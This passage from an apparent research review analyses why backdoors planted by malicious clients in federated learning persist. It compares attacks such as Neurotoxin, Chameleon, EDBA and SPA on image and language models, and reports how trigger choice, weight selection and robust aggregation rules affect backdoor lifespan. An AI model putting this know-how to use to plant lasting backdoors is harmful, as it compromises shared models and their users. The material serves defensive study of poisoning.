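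In any one round, honest training leaves a change intact only along directions in which the loss is flat for every participating client. Sun and colleagues created their non-IID data by sorting the images by label, cutting them into 200 blocks and giving each of 100 clients 2 blocks. If the server picks ten clients at random, there is about an 11% chance that none of them holds any images of a given class. Training in that round does not erode a change that only images of that class would correct. With evenly mixed data, a class is almost never missing from a round.

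The argument is weaker over many rounds, because other clients with the missing class will eventually take part. If the clients together hold the same data as before and no client's loss has negative curvature, a direction stays flat for every client only if it is also flat for the evenly mixed data. In that case, non-IID data increase the number of directions in which a backdoor doesn't decay during individual rounds, but not the number in which it never decays.

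Differences between clients can still slow the decay, because the server averages the clients' results. Suppose the average curvature in some direction is 10, with the same learning rate and local steps as before. If all ten clients have a curvature of 10, the difference halves in less than a round. If one client has a curvature of 100 and the other nine have none, that client removes the difference completely from its own copy, but the average of the ten copies still contains 90% of it. The difference then takes about 7 rounds to halve. The effect almost vanishes in gently curved directions. With an average curvature of 0.1, halving takes 69 rounds if the clients are alike and 72 if one client has all the curvature.

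Persistence also depended on the number of mislabelled images. The combining rules that failed to remove the effect of one image within ten rounds usually removed the effect of ten images in that time. Sun and colleagues suggest that a change covering ten images needs more room in the weights than a change covering one. If so, some of that room presumably lies in directions that honest training corrects.

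### Flat directions that can hold a backdoor

Nearly all directions in a neural network's weights are nearly flat, so if flatness alone were enough to make a change last, almost any change would. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, examined an image classifier with 410,880 weights. They sorted the directions by comparing the network with a simplified linear copy, in which 409,980 directions were flat and 900 were curved. By this count, about 99.8% of a random change lies along flat directions.

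Most of these flat directions are useless to an attacker because moving the weights along them does not change the model's output for any input, including triggered ones. For example, if a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, changing the weights to 4 and 1.5 still gives six times the input. Of the 409,980 flat directions, 383,232 were of this kind. In the original network, which is not linear, these symmetries hold only approximately.

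*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that some networks built with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, have many Hessian eigenvalues that are exactly zero whatever data they train on. A direction that is flat for all data is also flat for triggered inputs, so a small movement along it can't create a backdoor.

Changes in the remaining 26,748 directions do alter the output, but only for input patterns that barely vary in the training data. For example, the dark corner pixel is seldom or never bright in honest images, so honest training does not correct its weight, but the white square makes it bright. Kühn and Rosenow do not discuss backdoors, but their count suggests that a lasting one would need directions that are flat on honest data and curved on triggered data, and these are a small minority.

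Many backdoors fade even though many flat directions are available, possibly because an attacker who trains a model without regard to later rounds has no reason to keep the change within those directions. The part of the change that matters for the trigger may lie mostly in the few directions that honest training corrects.

### Neurotoxin as a test

Zhang and colleagues designed Neurotoxin to place a backdoor in weights that honest training would change little. They relied on an observation from earlier work on training efficiency that a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of the size of an honest update. A Neurotoxin client uses the latest change in the shared model to predict which weights honest clients will change most in the next round, and it avoids changing those weights. The attack is otherwise the same as an ordinary backdoor attack.

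Neurotoxin selects weights that receive small updates, but according to the formula in *FL-WBC*, it should select weights with low curvature. A weight at a sharp minimum of the loss receives almost no update, yet if an attacker moves it, honest training will quickly move it back. Neurotoxin's rule can therefore work only if small updates and low curvature tend to occur together. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) gives some reason to expect this, since it found that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in the few directions with the highest curvature.

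The main experiments trained a small next-word predictor on posts from the website Reddit. The table gives 50% lifespans for three sets of trigger phrases:

| Trigger set | Rounds with a malicious client | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| 2 | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 18 | 54 |
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 235 |
| 2 | 100 | 108 | 173 |
| 3 | 100 | 159 | 173 |

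In the first row, the ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. In a larger simulation, with 100 clients per round, the lifespan was 56 rounds for the ordinary backdoor and 154 for Neurotoxin's.

Neurotoxin's advantage shrinks as the attack gets longer. After 40 poisoned rounds, its backdoors lasted three to six times as long as ordinary ones, but after 100 the difference for the third trigger set was only 14 rounds. The individual figures are also noisy, so small differences between single entries in the table mean little. For that trigger set, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 235 rounds after 80 poisoned rounds and 173 after 100, although more poisoning should have made it stronger.

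The results by trigger length are closer to a direct test of the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues shortened a trigger from three words to two and then to one. Single common words appear often in honest text, so honest training should keep adjusting the weights that process them. The ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then to 32, as expected from the one-weight argument. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 123, 93 and 122 rounds, with no clear trend. Its advantage was greatest for the single word, where the ordinary backdoor was most exposed to honest training.

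Avoiding the weights that honest clients update most leaves the malicious client fewer weights with which to learn the backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues made the restriction much wider, one backdoor lasted 6 rounds, compared with 44 with no restriction. A restricted attack also needs more rounds to implant the backdoor. When *DOPA* (2025) re-tested Neurotoxin with an attack window of 50 rounds, it found a much lower ASR than the original paper had reported. The ASR was considerably higher with a window of 100 rounds.

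### Where Neurotoxin made little difference

If honest clients hardly change the weights a backdoor relies on, Neurotoxin should gain the attacker little by avoiding the weights they update most. Several of its smaller improvements fit this explanation. In one type of backdoor, the attacker relabels images of one class as another, and honest clients with correctly labelled images of that class train directly against it. On CIFAR-10, this backdoor lasted 116 rounds with the ordinary attack and 279 with Neurotoxin. The gain was proportionally smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images in each, where the backdoor lasted 943 rounds with the ordinary attack and 1,723 with Neurotoxin.

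The ordinary backdoor thus lasted about eight times as long when honest clients had a tenth as much data contradicting it. This is roughly what we would expect from the corner-pixel example, where a tenth of the relevant data means a tenth of the curvature and ten times the halving time. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the number of poisoned rounds, so the close match may be partly luck.

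Neurotoxin did not significantly improve on the ordinary attack in GPT-2, a language model of about 120 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how easily the ordinary attack inserts a backdoor into GPT-2. The ordinary backdoor also lasted much better there than in the small next-word predictor. One possible reason is that a larger model has more directions that honest training scarcely uses, but they did not test this. Neurotoxin also brought little gain on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, where the ordinary attack again inserted a backdoor easily.

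In another experiment, the server applied only the largest entries of each combined update. This weakened Neurotoxin on the Reddit task but did not stop it. The rule should be a good defence, since Neurotoxin avoids the weights with the largest honest updates, but presumably some of the malicious changes were large enough for the server to keep.

### Noise and interrupted attacks

The server can also add a little random noise to the weights. This is a weak form of differential privacy, a technique for limiting what a model reveals about any one person's data. On the Reddit task, noise reduced the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41, a larger drop even in proportion. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest training already disturbs the weights that hold the ordinary backdoor, so a little noise adds less disruption there. Neurotoxin uses weights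 that honest training normally changes little, but noise disturbs those too.

The formula for $\delta$ does not predict this result on its own, because if a server added the same noise to the attacked model and its twin, the difference between them would stay the same to first order. Noise must instead weaken the backdoor by moving the weights around it. Noise can also build up in flat directions, where honest training doesn't pull the weights back, while in curved directions later rounds remove part of each round's noise.

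Honest training between malicious contributions had a milder effect. When the attacker took part in every second round, letting honest clients partly undo its work in between, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 51. Neurotoxin lost proportionally less, the reverse of the result with noise. This fits the idea that random disturbance affects its weights but honest updates largely do not. However, each comparison used only one trigger set, and a change of four or six rounds in the ordinary backdoor's lifespan could easily be chance.

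### The curvature of the backdoor's own loss

A backdoor can survive because honest training leaves its weights alone, or because it still works after they have moved. The second possibility depends on a different Hessian. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss from the first section, and let $u$ be the change that honest training makes to the weights. For a small $u$,

$$L_b(w+u) \approx L_b(w) + \nabla L_b(w)\cdot u + \tfrac12\,u^{\top}H_b\,u ,$$

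where $H_b$ is the Hessian of the backdoor loss. The backdoor weakens as $L_b$ rises.

Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on whether honest training pushes the model towards the backdoor or away from it. If the honest and backdoor gradients point the same way, honest training also lowers the backdoor loss, which preserves the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect outside federated learning. Honest training reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70% when the similarity of the two gradients was 0.20, but left it at 100% when the similarity was 0.60.

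If the attacker has already brought the backdoor loss close to its minimum, the gradient of that loss is small and the last term matters most. A small $H_b$ then means that the weights can change somewhat without destroying the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue of $H_b$ at the end of the attack, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin reduced the largest eigenvalue from 899 to 210 and the trace from 2,331 to 668. The backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 rounds to 405, although the paper elsewhere gives 279 for what seems to be the same backdoor. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, the trace fell from 0.097 to 0.027 and the lifespan rose from 278 rounds to 416.

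In both cases, the less curved backdoor lasted longer. But the trace does not predict lifespan across tasks. Neurotoxin's trace on CIFAR-10 was thousands of times larger than the ordinary attack's on Sentiment140, yet its reported lifespan was longer.

These measurements show that Neurotoxin's backdoors tolerate movement better, but they don't confirm the explanation in *FL-WBC*, which concerns the Hessian of the honest loss. Neurotoxin was meant to expose its backdoors to less movement. Both effects could help the backdoors last, and the lifespans alone can't show how much each contributes. Separating them would require multiplying Neurotoxin's $\delta$ by the honest clients' Hessians, as Sun and colleagues did for their own attack, and dividing by the size of $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues don't report this measurement.

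## What makes one backdoor last longer than another?

The choice of trigger can matter more than the choice of attack. Dai and Li tried an ordinary attack with two triggers. The backdoor had a 50% lifespan of 40 rounds when the trigger was random noise blended into the whole image, and 627 rounds when it was a fixed pixel pattern that worked only on images from certain classes. Chameleon, the attack they designed for durability, lasted 184 rounds with the first trigger and 1,566 with the second. Switching to Chameleon multiplied the lifespan by 2.5 to 4.6, while switching triggers multiplied it by 8.5 to 15.7.

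If a backdoor lasts because honest training leaves certain weights unchanged, the attacker's choices presumably affect how much the backdoor relies on those weights. Researchers have proposed that persistence depends on how rare the trigger is, how the network represents triggered inputs internally, how many versions of the trigger the malicious clients train on, and how those clients space their contributions. Most of the evidence compares attacks that differ in more than one way, so the fact that one backdoor outlasts another is weak support for any particular cause.

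### Rare triggers

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared backdoors that made an image classifier label certain cars as birds, including green cars and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. In their single-round attack, the backdoor reached an ASR of almost 100% and then faded. Over the 95 honest rounds that followed, the striped-wall backdoor faded less than the green-car one.

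One possible explanation is that green cars look more like the honest clients' images, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite the green-car backdoor. The experiment does not test this. The two triggers differ in many ways besides rarity, and only the malicious client had any images of either. The test images for each backdoor were also rotated and cropped copies of three photographs, so the difference in persistence could come from those particular pictures.

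Dai and Li offer another explanation for a similar result. In their experiments, the striped-wall backdoor lasted about four times as long as the racing-stripe one. Their 50% lifespans were 1,106 and 264 rounds under Chameleon, and 283 and 70 under the best of three older attacks. They point out that the striped walls look much alike from photo to photo, while racing stripes vary in colour and position. To check this explanation, they used a pixel pattern as the trigger and varied the positions of its corner pixels. The backdoor faded sooner the more the pattern varied. This is a better test than comparing walls with racing stripes, because they changed only the amount of variation in the trigger. However, varied patterns were also harder to plant, so those backdoors may have faded sooner because they were weaker to begin with.

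The argument from rarity is more convincing for text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also attacked a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, so that it completed a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of this model's weights. Each client updated only the embeddings of words that occurred in its text. With 100 random clients per round, a word that one client in ten uses gets an update in almost every round, while a word that one client in a thousand uses gets one in fewer than one round in ten. In the other rounds, the rarer word's embedding stays as the attacker left it.

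The results fit this account. Backdoors with a common trigger sentence faded sooner, though even a fairly poor one stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors also faded sooner when the word they made the model predict was uncommon, possibly because honest text containing a common word keeps training the model to predict it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared whole sentences and did not vary the rarity of the trigger and the output separately. The *Neurotoxin* experiment with shortened triggers came closer to a test, but it changed the triggers' length as well as how common they were.

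The image and text curves also had different shapes. In the image classifier, the ASR dropped soon after the attack, then rose again without further malicious updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker's model was in a small region of weights where the backdoor worked, surrounded by models without it. Honest clients, who trained with a higher learning rate, first pushed the shared model out of that region, and later training probably brought it back to a region with the backdoor. The text model's ASR did not dip this way, which they attribute to its rarely updated embeddings. Measuring lifespan only up to the first reading below the threshold would miss the image classifier's recovery.

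*Attack of the Tails* (2020) presented a family of "edge-case" backdoors, which use inputs from the tail of the data distribution. These inputs look easy to classify but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. The attacks worked on image classification, character recognition, next-word prediction and sentiment analysis. Later authors disagree about whether using such inputs makes backdoors last longer. Dai and Li credit the paper with the argument that it does, because tail inputs seldom conflict with other participants' data. Liu and colleagues write that the method improved stealth but not persistence.

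Persistence also depends on whether honest clients hold examples that contradict the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave all the trigger images to the malicious client, and said that a backdoor whose trigger resembles honest data still takes hold but fades faster. Sun (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, allowed honest clients to have correctly labelled examples of the targeted task. This setting is harder for the attacker, and more realistic when the trigger is something people ordinarily photograph or type.

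### Honest data that weakens or supports a backdoor

Dai and Li ran the most direct experiment on how honest clients' data affects a backdoor's persistence. They planted the striped-wall backdoor in round 3,000, kept the malicious client's data the same, and removed one class of images at a time from the honest clients' later training. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed car images and faded sooner when they removed bird images. Removing any other class made little difference.

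They call the car images "interferers" and the bird images "facilitators". A car in front of a striped wall looks much like any other car, so honest training on ordinary cars pulls the model back towards the right answer. They argue that ordinary birds have the opposite effect, because honest clients keep teaching the model what counts as a bird. If the model has learned to represent the striped-wall cars similarly to birds, this training also refreshes the backdoor.

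The experiment does isolate the honest data as a cause, because nothing else changed. It is less clear that the resemblance between images explains the effect. A classifier gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. For an image whose correct label is $y$, the usual loss is $L=-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y,\\ p_k & \text{if } k \neq y. \end{cases}$$

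Training moves each score against its gradient, so every image raises the score of its own class and lowers all the others. If the honest clients have no birds, none of their images raises the "bird" score. The model gradually stops answering "bird" to any image, including cars in front of striped walls, so the ASR falls. If the honest clients have no cars, the model gradually stops answering "car", which is the main alternative to "bird" on these images. Removing ships or frogs has little effect on either answer, so this explanation also fits the third result.

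Accuracy on ordinary birds would help tell the two explanations apart. If it collapsed along with the attack success rate, the model had stopped recognizing birds in general. For the run without cars, a model trained the same way but without the attack would show how often these cars are labeled as birds even without a backdoor.

Dai and Li also varied the share of poisoned images in the malicious client's training data, keeping the honest data fixed. A larger share lowered the average ASR and shortened the backdoor's lifespan. They explain that a model trained mostly on poisoned images never learns to distinguish a striped-wall car from an ordinary one, so training on honest car images directly weakens the backdoor. But a larger share of poisoned images also leaves fewer ordinary images of every class, so the experiment doesn't show that the lack of ordinary cars in particular caused the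 effect.

### Similarity inside the network

Chameleon is based on this idea. An image classifier first turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the inner layers have detected, and then uses the embedding to assign a label. A Chameleon client trains the model to give triggered images embeddings close to those of the target class and far from those of their original class. In the striped-wall example, it moves the embeddings of the striped-wall cars towards those of the birds and away from those of the other cars.

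All the attacks in the comparison faced norm clipping, and for each backdoor they had the same attack window. The window was 230 rounds for the two car backdoors above. On CIFAR-100, Dai and Li used bicycles on a black background as the trigger and a window of 150 rounds. Chameleon had a 50% lifespan of 661 rounds in that test, compared with 229 for the best older attack.

These figures show that Chameleon's backdoors last longer, but Chameleon replaces the malicious client's whole training method, and any part of the change could be responsible. Another test is more informative because it varied only how strongly the malicious client pulled triggered images towards the target class. A stronger pull always made the backdoor last longer when the trigger was a varied pixel pattern, but a moderate pull worked best for racing stripes. Dai and Li reason that a pixel pattern is easy to tell from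 ordinary images, so the model can pull it towards the target class freely, whereas a car with a racing stripe is so similar to other cars that a stronger pull makes the two harder to separate. This explanation is plausible, but a stronger pull may also plant the backdoor more firmly during the attack, and a difference in lifespan alone can't rule this out.

The model also made a large difference. When Dai and Li replaced an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one of the same type, the ordinary attack's 40% lifespan on the striped-wall task dropped from 215 rounds to 13, Neurotoxin's from 221 to 7, and Chameleon's from 1,120 to 567. These drops count against a simple rule that larger models hold backdoors longer, which Neurotoxin's results on GPT-2 might suggest. But depth did not always shorten the lifespan. On the racing-stripe task, Chameleon's backdoor lasted longer in the deeper network.

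Differences between clients' data had no consistent effect on how long the backdoor lasted. The next table gives the bicycle backdoor's 50% lifespans as the clients' data became more skewed. FedProx is a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model.

| Skew in the data | Chameleon, FedAvg | Neurotoxin, FedAvg | Chameleon, FedProx | Neurotoxin, FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
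| Mild | 661 | 112 | 1,522 | 472 |
| Moderate | 261 | 230 | 422 | 187 |
| Strong | 393 | 214 | 508 | 250 |

In three of the four columns, the backdoor lasts longest when the skew is mildest. In *FL-WBC*, by contrast, more skew made the attack's effect last longer, though usually by only a round or two. The two results may be compatible, because skew affects both honest and malicious clients. It can make honest clients' corrections less regular, as *FL-WBC* argues, but it may also leave malicious clients with fewer images of the two classes that matter to the attack, as Dai and Li point out.

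Backdoors lasted longer under FedProx than under FedAvg in five of the six comparisons, as expected if honest clients' updates wear a backdoor away, since FedProx limits how far those updates move the model. The exception was Neurotoxin under moderate skew, which lasted 230 rounds under FedAvg and 187 under FedProx.

### More versions of the trigger, or more rounds?

Liu and colleagues argue that a backdoor lasts longer if the model has learned the trigger more completely. Their trigger has four parts, each a group of white pixels. In an older method, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), four malicious clients each train on one part. In the new method, 14 malicious clients each train on a different combination of one, two or three parts. The test images carry all four parts.

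The new attack and the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) both planted the backdoor late in training and finished in the same round. On MNIST, the attack success rate 120 rounds later was 99.5% for the new attack and 64.6% for DBA. The gap was 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 57 on traffic signs.

To support their explanation, they used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot how the model represents clean and triggered images. The two groups stayed further apart with the new attack, and the distance between them shrank more slowly. But a model that labels two groups of images differently will usually represent them differently too, so the plots may show the same persistence in another form without explaining it.

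The new attack also uses more malicious clients and more poisoned rounds than DBA, 14 of each compared with 4. Liu and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels about the same in both attacks and ran two controls. In one, the four DBA clients spread the same amount of poison over 14 rounds, and in the other, 14 clients did. Spreading the poison over more rounds made the backdoor last longer even without the new combinations, but the effect of using more clients was unclear. They conclude that the extra rounds and the combinations both help, so the main comparison with DBA overstates the effect of the combinations alone.

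The rest of the gain could come from the new training patterns' resemblance to the complete trigger used in the test, rather than from their variety. They contain two of the trigger's four parts on average, while DBA's contain one. If so, a single pattern with three parts might do as well as all 14 combinations. The gain could also come from poisoning fewer images, since a smaller share of poisoned images gave a longer lifespan. With the total number of altered pixels held constant, the new attack had only a seventh as many poisoned images in each training batch. However, Liu and colleagues report that reducing this share had little effect in their own tests.

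### Separating triggered inputs or blending them in

Two attacks from 2025 are based on opposite principles but have similar reported results. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents EDBA, which is designed to separate the backdoor from the main task. EDBA adjusts the trigger during training so that the model's output for an image with the trigger differs as much as possible from its output for the same image without it. The researchers reason that honest updates, which concern only the main task, will then have little effect on the backdoor.

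The EDBA paper tested persistence on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data. The server used FLAME, a defence that clusters the clients' updates and adds random noise. Malicious clients could take part in the first 400 rounds, after which only honest clients trained. EDBA's attack success rate stayed high and stable for over 1,000 rounds, although the paper doesn't specify whether that count includes the attack period. The success rates of Neurotoxin and an ordinary attack with a fixed patch gradually declined.

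The fixed patch is a weak comparison because, in another experiment under FLAME, its attack success rate reached only 9.3%, no more than a model without a backdoor might score. Neurotoxin reached 94.5% in that experiment, so its decline is more informative.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, instead tried to blend the backdoor into the main task by giving triggered images the same internal features as ordinary images of the target class. In their view, a backdoor learned as a separate task stands out from honest training and gets diluted by averaging with honest updates, while one that resembles extra knowledge about the target class does not conflict with those updates.

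In SPA's persistence test, 3 of 100 clients were malicious, and the attack lasted 100 rounds. SPA's attack success rate stayed above 90% for the remaining 900 rounds, which were all honest. Most of the older attacks faded quickly, but A3FL's backdoor lasted about as well as SPA's, although A3FL does not merge features the way SPA does.

If separating the two tasks and merging them both lead to a long-lived backdoor, neither principle seems necessary. However, EDBA, SPA and A3FL all optimise the trigger against the current model. Such a trigger, like A3FL's patch, might work even on a model that nobody had attacked. Zhu and colleagues describe SPA's trigger as exploiting an inherent vulnerability of the shared model, a "natural backdoor".

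The risk is probably greater for SPA than for EDBA, because SPA's trigger is optimised to push the model's answer towards the target label. EDBA's trigger only has to change the output, and an unattacked model might respond to it with any wrong label. Comparing each attacked model with one trained the same way without the attacker would show whether the risk is real in either case.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the trigger optimisation from SPA and kept the rest, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to 68.1%. The optimised trigger therefore accounts for a large part of the attack's success. But they measured this at the end of the attack window, so the result doesn't show how quickly the backdoor would have faded without the optimisation.

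Wang and colleagues come closer to separating the trigger's effect from that of the training method. They added EDBA's trigger to Neurotoxin, with malicious clients present only in the first 200 rounds. The backdoor had a higher attack success rate and lasted longer than with Neurotoxin alone. The rest of Neurotoxin stayed the same, so the trigger must have made the difference. They also added the trigger to A3FL, which already optimises its own, and the attack success rate again stayed higher. This suggests that the aim of the optimisation matters too, which would support their argument for separation. They plot both results as curves but give no figures for the gain, and neither experiment shows how the new trigger performs on an unattacked model.

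### Intermittent and continuous attacks

A malicious client can submit poisoned updates in every round of the attack window or only in some rounds. According to *STAIN-FL*, which compared the two schedules, continuous poisoning produces a strong backdoor that erodes quickly, while sparse poisoning produces a weaker one that resists dilution.

The experiment used 1,900 surveillance videos and four clients, and every client took part in all 1,000 rounds. The malicious client held 38% of the clients' videos, so it had far more influence than one phone among thousands would. As in Neurotoxin, it changed only weights that had received the smallest updates. The researchers tried five limits on how many weights it could change, two combining rules and both schedules, and averaged five runs of each of the 20 settings.

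The best-known result comes from one of the five limits. With the fewest weights available and FedAvg as the combining rule, the ASR took 250 post-attack rounds to settle below 25% after an intermittent attack and 53 after a continuous one. The full set looks different:

| Weights the client could change | Intermittent, FedAvg | Continuous, FedAvg | Intermittent, FedProx | Continuous, FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
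| Fewest | 250 | 53 | 110 | 198 |
| Second fewest | 127 | 81 | 134 | 90 |
| Middle | 58 | 70 | 84 | 92 |
| Second most | 55 | 95 | 160 | 179 |
| Most | 111 | 110 | 109 | 120 |
| Average | 120 | 82 | 119 | 136 |

The intermittent backdoor took longer to settle than the continuous one in only four of the ten pairs. Under FedAvg, its average is higher only because of the first row. Without that row, the averages are 88 rounds for the intermittent attack and 89 for the continuous one. Under FedProx, the continuous backdoor lasted longer on average.

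The gap between intermittent and continuous attacks is smaller if we count all post-attack rounds with an ASR of at least 25%. Under FedAvg, the average is 336 rounds for intermittent attacks and 301 for continuous ones. Under FedProx, the averages are 308 and 316, respectively. Even in the setting with 250 rounds against 53, this count is 382 against 290. So the large difference depends partly on the rule for deciding when a noisy curve has settled.

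*STAIN-FL* also reports that one intermittent backdoor never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. The continuous attack with the same limit and combining rule didn't either, so the intermittent schedule can't explain the persistence. Changing only the few least-updated weights might explain it, as the Neurotoxin account would predict, but the same two attacks did settle below 20% with FedProx, after 506 and 738 rounds. The 20% level is also hard to interpret because it includes any crimes the model would miss in the dark anyway.

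The results show that a backdoor with a higher peak attack success rate (ASR) doesn't necessarily last longer. Under FedAvg, the continuous attacks reached an average peak ASR of 77.1%, compared with 56.7% for the intermittent ones, yet they didn't stay above 25% for longer. But the intermittent attacks presumably also poisoned fewer rounds, so the two groups differ in the amount of poisoning as well as its spacing.

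Zhu and colleagues varied when a single malicious client took part in training, while keeping its number of rounds at roughly ten. In one version, the server selected the client at random during a 100-round window. In two others, the client took part in ten consecutive rounds at the start or end of the window. SPA's backdoor lasted in all three cases. This suggests that spacing matters little, but only for an attack whose ASR hardly falls on any schedule. A backdoor that normally fades within a hundred rounds would give a more sensitive test.

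When in training the attack happens may matter more. Liu and colleagues found that backdoors planted before the model had converged had a lower ASR both at first and later on, particularly for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Their explanation, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues also gave for model replacement, is that honest updates largely cancel out near convergence. Because the early backdoors started with a lower ASR, their lower ASR later doesn't by itself show that they decayed faster. The attacks in *STAIN-FL* began in round 50 of 1,000, so honest updates may have changed the model more than they would have after a late attack.

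Studies seem to conflict on whether spacing out malicious contributions makes a backdoor last longer. In *Neurotoxin*, backdoors had shorter lifespans when the attacker took part only in every second round. In Liu and colleagues' controls, spreading a fixed amount of poison over more rounds made the backdoor last longer. This raised the number of poisoned rounds from 4 to 14, which may explain the result. That explanation would also fit Vuillod and colleagues' finding that longer attack windows lead to longer lifespans. Gaps between contributions could still weaken the backdoor somewhat. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the number of malicious contributions fixed and vary only the gaps, using an attack whose backdoor fades.

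## Do the findings hold when attacks are compared under the same conditions?

The studies in the last section differ in how many clients the attacker controls, how those clients get into a round, how uneven the data are and what the server does with the updates. The backdoor lifespans they report are therefore hard to compare. Vuillod and colleagues point out that testing even a single attack fairly raises many methodological questions.

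Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run many attacks and defences in one framework. The figures below come from its first version, released in July 2025. The attacker controls 10% of the clients and starts attacking after the model has converged. The attack window lasts 300 rounds and is followed by 300 honest rounds. The threshold for lifespan is 50%. For CIFAR-10, the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, so a round includes one malicious client on average, and about a third of the rounds include none. The other image dataset, FEMNIST, contains handwritten letters and digits from 3,550 writers, each treated as a client. The server picks 30 of these clients per round, and about three are malicious.

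### Five attacks in one set-up

The table gives each attack's mean ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack window, followed by its lifespan, with FedAvg as the combining rule. IBA, a 2023 attack, trains a second network to generate its trigger.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, lifespan | FEMNIST, ASR | FEMNIST, lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Distributed (DBA) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
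| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

A lifespan of 299 is censored: the run ended before the backdoor did, so the table can't rank A3FL and IBA on CIFAR-10.

The edge-case attack's lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 also needs careful interpretation. Its ASR peaked at only 50.5%, so the backdoor barely reached the threshold even during the attack. The lifespan would be zero whether the backdoor vanished immediately afterwards or its ASR stayed near 45% for all 300 rounds.

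The ranking of attacks changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the plain patch lasted 263 rounds and A3FL lasted beyond the end of the run, while on FEMNIST both fell below 50% within 50 rounds. Dao and colleagues attribute A3FL's weaker result on FEMNIST to the small greyscale images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger.

Text backdoors lasted well even without a special durability method. In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues attacked a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts and a sentiment classifier trained on tweets for 200 rounds, and the ASR stayed above 95% for the 200 honest rounds that followed. In the *Neurotoxin* experiments, the ASR of ordinary backdoors on Reddit fell below 50% after 11 to 159 rounds. The two results don't contradict each other, because the *BackFed* attack was much stronger, with a tenth of all clients taking part and scaling their updates. They show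 that the strength of an attack can matter as much as any technique for making it last.

### Robust aggregation can lengthen a lifespan

Dao and colleagues repeated the experiments with other combining rules. The geometric median takes the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum keeps the update that lies closest to its neighbours, FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, and the robust learning rate reverses the change to any weight on which too few clients agree. The lifespans, in rounds, were as follows:

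| Combining rule | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Patch, FEMNIST | Edge-case, FEMNIST | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 263 | 48 | 198 | 299 | 40 |
| Median | 6 | 0 | 50 | 92 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 49 | 36 | 292 | 64 |
| Geometric median | 70 | 156 | 139 | 297 | 207 |
| FoolsGold | 30 | 130 | 86 | 126 | 175 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 | 132 | 3 | 0 |
| Norm clipping | 127 | 51 | 184 | 299 | 78 |
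| Robust learning rate | 97 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

Every alternative to FedAvg shortened the patch's lifespan on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, the geometric median more than tripled it and FoolsGold nearly tripled it. These two rules also made A3FL's backdoor last four to five times as long on FEMNIST.

The backdoors that lasted longer had usually started stronger. On FEMNIST, the patch's ASR at the end of the attack was 65.2% with FedAvg and 99.4% with the geometric median. Dao and colleagues explain that the median and the trimmed mean can't stop a repeated attack because the malicious clients poison only part of their data, so their updates differ little from honest ones. That explains why such a rule may not help, but not why it would make the backdoor stronger than plain averaging.

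The rules perform differently against a single round of scaled updates. On CIFAR-10, norm clipping and the trimmed mean kept the patch's ASR below 1%. The ASR reached 75.8% with Krum, which had best resisted the patch when the attack was spread over 300 rounds. Several malicious clients submitted similar scaled updates, so Krum tended to choose one of them.

Differences in starting strength also make it hard to tell whether rare triggers last longer. Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally outlast patches, and with FedAvg on FEMNIST the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds and the patch 48. But the edge-case backdoor started at 91.6% and the patch at 65.2%. With the trimmed mean, the geometric median and FoolsGold, the patch also started above 85%, and it outlasted the edge-case backdoor each time. Much of the apparent advantage of rare triggers could come from their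 higher starting strength.

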